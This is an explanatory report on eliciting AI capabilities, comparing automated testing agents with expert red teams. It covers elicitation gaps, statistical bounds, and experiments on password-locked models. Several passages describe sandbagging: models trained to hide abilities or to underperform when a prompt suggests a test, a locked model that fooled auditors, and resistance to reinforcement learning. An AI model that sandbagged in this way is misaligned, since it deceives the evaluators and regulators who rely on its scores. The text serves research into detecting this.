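# Drawing out AI capabilities: automated testing agents compared with expert human testers

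## What it means to draw out a model's capability

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Governments, AI companies and independent testers do it to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a company's network or work with a dangerous virus. Testers call the model they are measuring the target model. Its score depends partly on its training and partly on how they test it. A model that fails when one tester types in a plain question may succeed when another gives it clearer instructions, a set of tools and a few more hours. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performs under one way of testing and how well it would perform under a better one.

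A low score can therefore come from an incapable model or from a weak test. The distinction matters because many proposed rules for advanced AI use a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a required action, such as tighter security or a delayed release. If testing is weak, a model can exceed the threshold but still score below it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI, treats a claim about ability that leaves out the method as a claim about only one testing configuration. It cites METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, which found that on some tasks, changing the elicitation affected results far more than moving from one model version to the next.

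An expert red team is a group of skilled people, with time, tools and knowledge of the field, who try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities or break its safeguards. An automated tester is an AI agent that plans and runs the testing of a target model with little or no human help. "Automated evaluation" usually means something much more limited, a fixed set of questions that software marks. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, described such question sets as "broad but shallow" and useful for deciding where to test in more depth, which an automated tester would then do.

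### From a better prompt to further training

The easiest thing for a tester to change is the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives. Asking the model to plan before it acts, or to split a problem into parts, takes minutes and sometimes turns a failure into a success. Giving the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, takes a little more work. With a Python interpreter, for example, the model can run a program instead of predicting what it would print.

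Repeated tries use even more of the test-time budget, which is the tokens, hours or money that a target model may use on a task. (Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, in which a model reads and writes.) If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent try, it solves the task at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is about 65%. Someone then has to pick out the good attempt. That is easy when the task is to break into a program, since the attack either works or fails, but much harder when the output is a laboratory procedure that only an experiment could check.

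A scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop in which it takes a step, reads the result, makes a note and takes the next step. Good scaffolds need skilled engineering. They also let a tester spend the token budget on one long attempt, in which the agent can find and fix its own mistakes. In AISI's mid-2026 study *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tests by about 25%. On a healthcare test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra effort helps where an agent can check its own work. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that levelling off can mean either that more effort does not help or that the set-up gave the model no way to use it.

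Testers can also run several copies of a model and have them criticise or debate one another's answers, which multiplies the cost. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, generally comes last because it requires good examples, people who know how to train models, and a developer willing to give access. METR (2024) nonetheless included basic fine-tuning among the minimum steps in its example guidelines for elicitation, reasoning that someone who stole the model, or an employee of the developer, could fine-tune it too.

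A hypothetical test has 100 tasks, each of which asks the model to find and exploit a flaw in a small program. A checker immediately confirms whether the attack works. Each row includes everything from the rows above it.

| What the tester provides | Tasks solved out of 100 (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| One plain question, one try | 12 |
| A rewritten prompt | 19 |
| A command line and Python | 34 |
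| Ten tries per task, keeping the best | 56 |
| A scaffold with notes and a loop for testing each attack | 67 |
| A second copy of the model as critic | 71 |
| Fine-tuning on 200 solved examples | 82 |

The score can rise from 34 to 56 without any improvement in the model. Suppose that, with its tools, the model always solves 30 of the tasks, solves another 40 one time in ten, and never solves the remaining 30. It would then solve an average of 30 + 4 = 34 tasks with one try at each, and about 30 + 26 = 56 with ten tries. If the capability threshold is 50, a tester who stopped after rewriting the prompt would report 19 and conclude that the model is below the threshold, while a tester who went on to the end would report 82 and warn that it is above. Even 82 is only the score this tester achieved, and it is harder to determine how far such a result can bound the model's true ability.

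Researchers measure the gains from elicitation using compute-equivalent gain. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, describe this as the multiplier on training compute that would produce the same improvement. AISI cites research that puts the gains from elicitation at between five and twenty times. A tester who skips elicitation may in effect be assessing a model trained with a fraction of the computing power.

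### Ability and safeguards

Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Safeguard testing checks whether these protections hold, while capability elicitation measures what the model can do without them. Neither result implies the other, since a model may be easy to trick into complying but unable to help with anything dangerous, or highly capable but well protected.

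*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that AISI's red team needed about six hours to get past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot and get it to give hacking tips. This is a good example of safeguard testing, since the time taken reflects how strong the protections were. Measuring the model's capability would require assessing how good the tips were.

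In a capability test, a refused task is scored as a failure even though the model may be able to do it. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off version, a copy of the model without the public product's refusals and filters. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists several needs, including the ability to switch safeguards off, access for fine-tuning, and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers.

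Removing refusals does not deal with sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, whether the model or its developer causes it. METR's guidelines note that a company could adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying skill. Active elicitation makes this harder because the tester is trying to undo this kind of failure.

### Three comparisons between AI and people

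Claims that AI "matches human experts" in this area can refer to any of three experiments.

In one kind of comparison, an agent and a person do the same task. Both might attack the same cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises, while researchers record how far each gets. This measures the agent's skill.

In one setup, an automated tester and a human tester each try to get the best performance from the same target model. The difference between the scores they obtain is an elicitation gap.

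The last kind is the uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes uplift as the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows.

Only the direct comparison between automated testers and an expert red team settles whether the automated testers draw out as much capability. The other experiments provide indirect evidence. Testing a model involves a lot of programming and debugging, so an agent that equals good engineers at engineering is a better candidate for the job, though it may still be poor at getting another model to perform. Uplift trials show what people get out of a model in practice, which can reveal abilities that automated tests missed or overrated.

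In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a comparison of AI and human testers, using harmless tasks. They had AI models, called "builders", each write a scaffold for a weaker target model, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were puzzles about what characters in a story believe, know or want. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers, tested its scaffold on the target, revised it, and submitted it for a hidden test of 3,900 questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran the target inside UserHarness, a scaffold that people had designed for this kind of puzzle.

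With a plain prompt the target scored 48.8%. The builders' scaffolds raised that to 76.3% on average over 57 runs, and to 91.2% in the best run. UserHarness, the human design, reached 93.9%. Scores depended heavily on the builder, with averages ranging from 56% for the weakest to 88% for the strongest. Checking against the sample questions more often made almost no difference to the final score. The gap between the human design and the best automated scaffold also varied by puzzle set. The automated scaffold led 100% to 95% on the most regular of the four sets, but trailed 84% to 98% on one that required guessing people's goals from their actions.

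This is encouraging for automation, with two reservations. UserHarness was a finished design, so no human team was working under the same limits as the builders. Also, in 31 of the 57 runs, the scaffold contained ordinary code that worked out some answers by fixed rules, so the target had less reasoning to do. The resulting scores partly reflect the builder's ability. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such code could make the target appear to have a skill it lacks, although a malicious user with access to a strong model might write the same code.

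### Who tests models now

AISI is probably the best-known public tester. It is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. METR works outside government. The developers also test their own models, and AISI asks to see their results, among other things.

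An inspectorate, an international body that checks whether the parties to an agreement keep it, would probably have fewer specialists than AISI and more models to cover. Few people know both virology and language models, and a new scaffold or fine-tuning method can make last year's test of an old model out of date. Automated testers are attractive because many copies can run at once and test every country's models the same way. The inspectorate would still need staff, judging by *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), which introduced an agent that writes and runs tests of other agents. About a third of the tests it generated needed debugging by hand. All the experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, so the figure may not apply to other models.

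### The UK institute's elicitation protocol

A testing body that wanted to automate elicitation would first need a written account of how to do it well. The closest thing to one is AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist from July 2025. Before then, AISI's researchers had worked inconsistently, and lessons from one model or task often did not transfer to the next.

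The protocol begins with testers measuring a baseline, the score before they try any elicitation techniques, so that they can tell whether a technique helped. They also decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a small pilot study to catch a broken set-up before the expensive runs begin. They keep the questions they practise on separate from the questions that produce the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It draws on AISI's work and suggests rough proportions: two to five questions for free experiment, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back until the end. A tester who tunes prompts on the final questions will get an inflated score that does not hold for new tasks, so elicitation can overstate a capability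 as well as understate it.

AISI's researchers report negative results along with positive ones. They say they do this to save colleagues from repeating failed experiments. An inspectorate would also find such records useful, because when a test finds no dangerous ability, the list of methods that did not work is the main evidence that the tester tried to draw one out.

The next step is to repair gross failures, which AISI calls "egregious" and which have little to do with ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found refusals and faults in the use of tools. METR's guidelines class a failure as "spurious" if a bug cuts off the task instructions, or if the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent. The tester should then fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success.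 If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, the guidelines say the tester should make an honest attempt to improve its reasoning on the practice tasks, then let any failure on the final test stand. Some failures fall between these two kinds because a fix for one task would harm performance on another. METR called the scheme informed guesswork and had not tested it experimentally.

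The last part of the protocol covers writing effective prompts, building scaffolds, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying known prompting techniques until none is left that might help. AISI acknowledges that this part is hard to standardise. It treats the more intuitive and creative elements as evolving norms and has a working group to maintain them.

Software can follow most of the rest, because baselines, pilots, separate question sets and logs are all procedures. The International Network's guidance already lets testers use a language model to refine their prompts. If experts keep a lasting advantage over automated testers, it will most likely be in craft. Under METR's guidelines, testers declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and another team then tries to raise it. This check would help show whether experts keep that advantage.

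## What a test can prove about the most a model can do

A working attack proves that the model can write one, but a failed attempt shows only that one way of asking, with one amount of effort, didn't produce one. Likewise, if the second team in METR's scheme raises the score, the first team's result was too low. Even if the second team fails to raise it, the score might still go higher, because another team could know something the first two didn't.

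In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities, since a success shows that the model can do at least that much, but cannot set an upper bound, a level the model cannot exceed. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a published test. When another group put the same model in a scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model is long out of date, but the example still shows that a first score can be far below what a model can do.

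Even a lower bound applies only to problems like those in the test. A model that solves 60% of a standard set of hacking problems will probably solve about 60% of further problems from the same set, but real company networks do not come from that set. Barnett and Thiergart worry that models could show more ability in real settings than they did in the test. But METR reported in its late-2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents doing software work usually did worse in messy real settings than on tests.

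### Defining the elicitation gap

Let S(t, e) be the average score that tester t gets from a particular model with effort e. If A is an automated tester and X is an expert red team, the elicitation gap between them at equal effort is

G(e) = S(X, e) − S(A, e).

A positive G means the experts got more out of the model than the automated tester did. G can change sign as effort grows. An automated tester that tries every known prompt in an hour may lead on the first day but trail after a month, when the experts have built something new. G also depends on how effort is measured. An expert's pay for one day might buy thousands of attempts by an agent, so the gap at equal cost can differ a lot from the gap at equal hours.

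Now let B be the best score that anyone has obtained from the model, and M the highest score that any tester could ever obtain. The remaining gap is

R = M − B.

Testers can measure G, the gap between the automated tester's score and the experts' score, by running both kinds of test. They cannot measure R, the gap between the best score and the model's maximum, M, because nobody knows M. If the experts hold the best score, the automated tester falls short of the maximum by G + R. An automated tester that matched the experts could still score far below M.

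### Why the joint score matters more than either

Suppose a test has 40 tasks. The automated tester gets the model to solve 12, the experts get it to solve 18, and between them they cover 20 different tasks. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Experts succeeded | Experts failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tester succeeded | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Automated tester failed | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

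G is six tasks, or 15 percentage points. Although the experts scored higher, the automated tester found two tasks that they missed. This proves that the model's maximum is above 18, and the best lower bound is 20. If the capability threshold is also 20, each tester alone would wrongly report that the model is below it. The two scores alone can't show whether the automated tester is redundant, because 12 and 18 are consistent with a joint score anywhere from 18, where the automated tester adds nothing, to 30, where the two have no task in common.

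The overlap between the two testers' results can be used to roughly estimate how many solvable tasks both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Here the experts solved 10 of the automated tester's 12 tasks, or 83%. If those 12 are a fair sample of what the model can do, the experts' 18 tasks are also about 83% of the total, so the total is 18 ÷ (10/12), or 21.6. Chapman's formula, which corrects for small numbers, gives (12 + 1)(18 + 1)/(10 + 1) − 1, or about 21.5. The testers solved 20 different tasks between them, so by either estimate they seem to have missed only one or two.

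That estimate is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the two testers miss things independently. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly the method can fail when that assumption is false. Theodoro used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from activity logs. With two logs that the same outage could interrupt, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised this to 269. In simulations where the estimate failed, its output often showed no sign of the problem.

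Experts and automated testers are also likely to share blind spots, because they know the same published techniques and both will find the easy tasks first. If 12 of the 20 unsolved tasks need a trick that neither knows, the estimate is still 21.5. Errors can also make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how mistakes in reading DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which inflates the estimated population. A run in which the model cheated and the checker wrongly recorded a success would have the same effect.

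The joint score also draws on two testers' effort, so comparing it with one tester's score is unfair. The experts might have reached 20 alone if they had also had the automated tester's budget. Taking the best result on every task also rewards luck. METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on each task had one of about 10 hours, which METR called heavily biased upward. In the 40-task example, rerunning the tasks that only one tester solved would show which successes were flukes.

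### How much a failed search tells

A failure is better evidence when the same search usually succeeds on models that do have the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this, written for harmful outputs, which carries over to capabilities. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, and q₀ the probability that it reports the capability in a model that lacks it. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the capability are multiplied by

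[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

If an expert campaign has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. A regulator who began at 50% should then put the chance at 10%. If an automated tester has the same q₀ but a q₁ of only 0.5, one failure lowers the chance from 50% to 36%. It would take four independent failures by the automated tester to outweigh one by the experts.

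Automated testers can easily do four runs, but the runs have to be independent. Kaur counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, so a hundred prompts from an expert, each based on the last reply, make up a single trial. Kaur would accept a fresh run with a new random seed and no shared memory as another trial. This seems too lenient for automated testers, because copies of the same agent may all miss the same trick.

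The formula also needs a value for q₁. Kaur suggests using a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often the testers' procedure finds it. Developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Experiments with a known right answer also supply this kind of measurement, but the measurement will be too optimistic if the target model behaves differently from the reference model when it recognises a test.

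### Bounding what people could do and what the model could do

The most a model can do depends on who might draw the ability out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes for elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something about real use unlocks behaviour that the test did not show. In both cases the developer uses a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces.

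How well a test shows the most that human adversaries could get from a model depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with theirs. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber the terrorists who might act alone, and each would probably be more skilled. They could not match everyone who works on open-source AI, but they could read the same published methods as a lone terrorist. The limit they find holds only for a fixed set of conditions, so testers have to repeat the work as methods improve, and the model has to stay secure on the developer's servers in the meantime.

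The model itself has no such yardstick, so the tester has to think of every reason why it might do worse in the test than in use. Redwood Research's list includes sandbagging, a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people where another approach would work better. The usual remedies are to prompt a version trained only to be helpful or to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, but either can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for fine-tuning and five for the final test. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and that task is in the final test, fine-tuning on the other tasks may leave the sandbagging in place.

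Human expertise can even hinder this kind of testing. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model that learned from human demonstrations might pick up a worse strategy than its own. For generalisation-bounding, an automated tester that matches the experts may still miss much of what a model can do, because the experts may miss it too.

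An inspectorate would need different bounds for different rules. For a rule on whether the public may use a model through a monitored service, it mainly needs human-bounding elicitation against criminals and other private users. For a rule on publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it also needs an allowance for future methods, because nobody can recall published weights. Rules about models that might act against their developers, including models used only inside a company, call for generalisation-bounding. For a rule that forbids a government to hold a model with some military ability, the inspectorate needs human-bounding again, this time against the government's own specialists.

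### Whether testers can defend their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's earlier *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers who rely on tests to argue that a model is safe should publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For an existing model, there are at least three assumptions: that the testers have considered all the relevant ways it could do harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out its abilities adequately. Forecasts about future models need at least seven more. Under the proposal, regulators should halt development if the developer cannot defend the assumptions.

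According to the paper, the assumption about elicitation is more likely to be justifiable for misuse than for autonomy, because testers can have a version of the model without safeguards and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. The paper finds no clear way at present to justify the assumption for a model that acts on its own. If applied strictly, the proposal would therefore stop work on any model whose safety argument depends on its being unable to cause harm autonomously. People who want a pause may welcome that, but an all-or-nothing test is less useful to a regulator who wants to rank models by risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) instead assigns a level of confidence to each part of such an "inability" argument and combines these levels into an overall figure.

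Some testers now state the assumptions behind their conclusions. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a table of key assumptions with OpenAI's assurances beside them. One assumption was that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques it knew would drastically improve performance. METR assumed the assurances were true without verifying them, so the justification was weak, but readers could see what the conclusion depended on.

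Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 better illustrates why this matters. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the model posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Other declarations are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks because it listed its elicitation methods but gave no empirical reason to think they matched what attackers would do. Declaring assumptions takes little effort and exposes weak arguments, but does little to strengthen them.

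### Amateurs and states

Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, which has far more money and specialists. States keep their abilities secret, so testers cannot tell how far short they fall.

The part about amateurs is out of date because it assumes that elicitation skill is scarce. In Qian and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the AI builders wrote effective scaffolds on their own. An amateur with a similar agent and budget could do much the same, unless the agent refused. An automated tester's score is therefore a rough guide to what a determined amateur could achieve. An inspectorate needs expert testers to estimate what more skilled people could achieve.

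The claim about states is harder to dispute, though it doesn't apply everywhere. A foreign government that cannot steal the weights has to use the same monitored service as everyone else. Barnett and Thiergart also note that a state may not bother with a model less capable than its own people, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper. Neither point helps much with an agreement between states, because the government under inspection may hold the weights and employ the engineers who know the model best. The inspectorate therefore cannot count on being the better tester.

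### Deciding with an imperfect bound

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failed attempts to draw out a capability can make an upper bound certain, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. But a regulator can act without certainty. In Kaur's scheme, the evidence required depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that approving a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the regulator starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. Failed attempts would then have to divide those odds by 100. Two expert campaigns like the one above would divide them by only 81, which is not enough, while three would divide them by 729.

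Scores can work in the same way if testers know roughly how wrong the scores might be. Let B be the joint score, r a cautious estimate of the remaining gap, and T the capability threshold. The inspectorate can treat the model as below the threshold if B + r < T. For example, a model with a joint score of 20 and an r of 5 passes if the threshold is 30.

This suggests that automated testers could be useful even if they never match experts, provided the amount that experts add is known and fairly steady. Suppose that, in many earlier comparisons, adding experts raised the automated score by between 6 and 10 tasks. An inspectorate with only the automated score of 12 could add 10 for the missing experts and 5 for the remaining gap. The total of 27 is below the threshold of 30, so it could pass the model without calling in the experts. If the threshold were 25, it would have to call them in. If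 experts had sometimes added 2 tasks and sometimes 25, the inspectorate could conclude almost nothing from the automated score.

METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It expected most projection methods to give less than 20 hours. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying, so a sizeable error in the measurement would not have changed its conclusion. The projection assumed that no breakthrough would speed up progress.

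That margin soon shrank. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. The best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. The staff member expected that if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. Better elicitation cannot fix this, because a model that solves nearly every task has almost no room to score higher.

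## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

Since nobody knows a real model's maximum score, some researchers deliberately hide an ability in a model. They know how well the model performs when the ability isn't hidden, so they can check how much of that performance a technique recovers.

### How researchers build and score a locked model

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most common kind of test model, the password-locked model. Researchers make one by fine-tuning a capable model on two sets of examples. In one set, every prompt contains a password and is paired with a good answer. In the other, the prompts have no password and are paired with answers from a much weaker model. The trained model does good work when the prompt contains the password and otherwise makes the kind of mistakes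 the weaker model makes.

The researchers then measure the model's score with the password, U, and without it, L. A tester who does not use the password tries to raise the score and reaches E. The share of the hidden performance that the tester has recovered is

(E − L)/(U − L).

If a model scores 80 with the password and 30 without it, a technique that raises its score to 70 has recovered 80% of the gap. The share can exceed 100% because a good technique may raise the score above U, the score with the password.

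Greenblatt and colleagues call an ability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which prompt. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the prompt would supply the ability.

Fine-tuning worked very well on these models. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. With poorer examples, written by a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that weaker model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples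 it received.

### What prompting, steering and fine-tuning recover

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several techniques on ordinary password-locked models and on a harder kind they trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal signals when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, recovered it in neither. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, but *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

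Whether steering works depends on how it is done. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured an internal signal while a model was answering honestly, then set the signal to that value while the model was underperforming. They tried this "grafting" on eleven password-locked models and on circuit-broken ones. They found that the lock behaves like a threshold, so a small push in the right direction has no effect.

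| Test model | Technique | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| The same eleven | Grafting | 94–101% |
| The same eleven | Random noise | 0–3% |
| Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model | Fine-tuning | 19% at most |
| The same model | Grafting | −11% |
| The circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game* | Grafting | 35% |

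The circuit-broken results are the worrying ones because fine-tuning recovered little of an ability that the model still had. Le and colleagues confirmed that the ability remained by giving the model the password, after which it performed almost as well as the original. In *The Elicitation Game*, by contrast, fine-tuning succeeded. The two teams built their models separately, and the results may differ because of how the models were built or how much they were fine-tuned.

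The choice of scoring method can also mislead. When the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, grafting seemed to have recovered 89%. But much of the text the model wrote was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. A tester who scored only the letters would have greatly overestimated how much ability grafting had restored, since an incoherent laboratory procedure is useless.

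Another problem with grafting is that it needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming answers were enough, and they could come from a harmless subject. A signal found with school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. However, the honest examples came from runs with the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. Grafting recovered about 90% of the hidden hazardous knowledge with these examples, compared with about 28% without any help from the password.

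The same difficulty applies to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told four models to answer questions badly, compared their internal activity with their activity under honest instructions, and switched off the components whose connections had weakened most. This recovered more performance than switching off random components, and lowered performance by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. To use this method on a model suspected of hiding abilities, a tester would first have to find out what its honest behaviour looks like.

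### The UK institute's auditing game

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a more realistic exercise, mostly with staff from AISI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, hid abilities. The other three were honest, but the red team had made them confusing. One overused double negatives, another switched languages at random, and the third was a small model padded to look bigger.

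A blue team of about the same size tried to work out which models were sandbagging. It first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes to check the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar, which was hiding abilities on many tasks, the only one fit to deploy.

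Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, smaller model, so its mistakes looked natural. The blue team tried a wide range of prompts, including Bible verses, and expected them to improve a sandbagging model more than an honest one. Cedar improved less than the small model it was imitating, so the prompting results made it even harder to catch.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its scores so sharply that the team changed its mind about the model. The team still got only two of the five models right overall, partly because it ran out of time. Oak hid its ability only on hacking exercises, and the team never trained it on one. Later analysis showed that training on a single example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

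Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so the recovered share is about 270%. Fine-tuning must have done more than remove the lock, perhaps by showing the model how to use its tools. Fine-tuning had similar effects on honest models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging.

False alarms of this kind matter less to a regulator measuring a model's capability than to one trying to detect deliberate underperformance. If one example raises the score of a model that isn't hiding its abilities by 10 points, the original test underrated the model and the higher score is the better estimate, unless the model merely memorised the example. For example, most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after training on one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning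 moves.

The training examples also had to come from the right task. Fine-tuning on other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but would not have exposed Oak. Redwood Research warned of this failure with the example of a model that sandbags only when asked to collude.

### Whether an automated tester could do the recovering

None of these studies compared an automated tester with an expert red team on the same locked models. The closest thing in the auditing game was the blue team's use of AI agents to read transcripts, which went badly. One agent reported strong evidence that an honest model was sandbagging, citing nonsensical arithmetic and a score suspiciously close to 50%. The people on the team were no harder to fool, so this is weak evidence about whether human or automated testers are better.

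*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools, some of which AI agents operate, but its test models have hidden behaviours rather than hidden abilities. An agent that is good at discovering a model's hidden behaviour may not be good at getting the model to write a working attack.

Even so, the results are fairly encouraging for automation, because the technique that worked best takes little skill. Someone chooses a correct example, trains the model on it many times, and keeps the version that scores highest. Software could do all of this if the developer allowed fine-tuning, and an expert would mainly contribute the example.

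That contribution could be hard to replace. In the auditing game, the examples came from a stronger Claude model. An inspectorate testing the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to supply them, and for advanced virology it might need a virologist to write them. No person could write examples of a task that only the model can do.

A tester who can recognise good answers but not write them can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often recovered most of the hidden performance. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later trained models that resisted this training on biosecurity and AI research tasks, but fine-tuning on worked examples still recovered the abilities quickly.

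Locked models would also be an inexpensive way to compare testers. Kaur's formula requires an estimate of how often a procedure finds an ability that is present. To get one, an inspectorate could give its automated tester and an expert team the same set of locked models and count how many each unlocked. It would need many models. Taylor and colleagues had ten, counting a practice round, and a single blue team, which they considered too few to estimate rates reliably.

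### How far locked models resemble real ones

Researchers hid all these abilities artificially, which Greenblatt and colleagues did because they knew of few natural cases to study. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. One plausible reason is that the lock is a shallow change from recent training, which a little more training can remove.

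Le and colleagues found some support for this worry. They used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform whenever a prompt suggested a test, which is closer to how sandbagging might arise on its own. Grafting worked when the models only had to choose an answer. When they wrote freely, the underperformance was spread through the text, and in three of the four usable training runs no graft recovered the ability without spoiling the writing.

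A locked model may still be harder to catch than a natural sandbagger in one respect. A model that decides to fail a test might reveal that decision in its written reasoning, but Cedar had no such decision to reveal because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly.

A more basic difference is that most abilities go unexpressed because the model lacks a tool, a good plan or enough time, not because anything hides them. GPT-4 Turbo was in this position before another group put it in a better scaffold. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not help to estimate what tools and scaffolds would add. Experiments with locked models therefore provide almost no evidence about scaffold-building, where skilled people may have their greatest advantage over automated testers.

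### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

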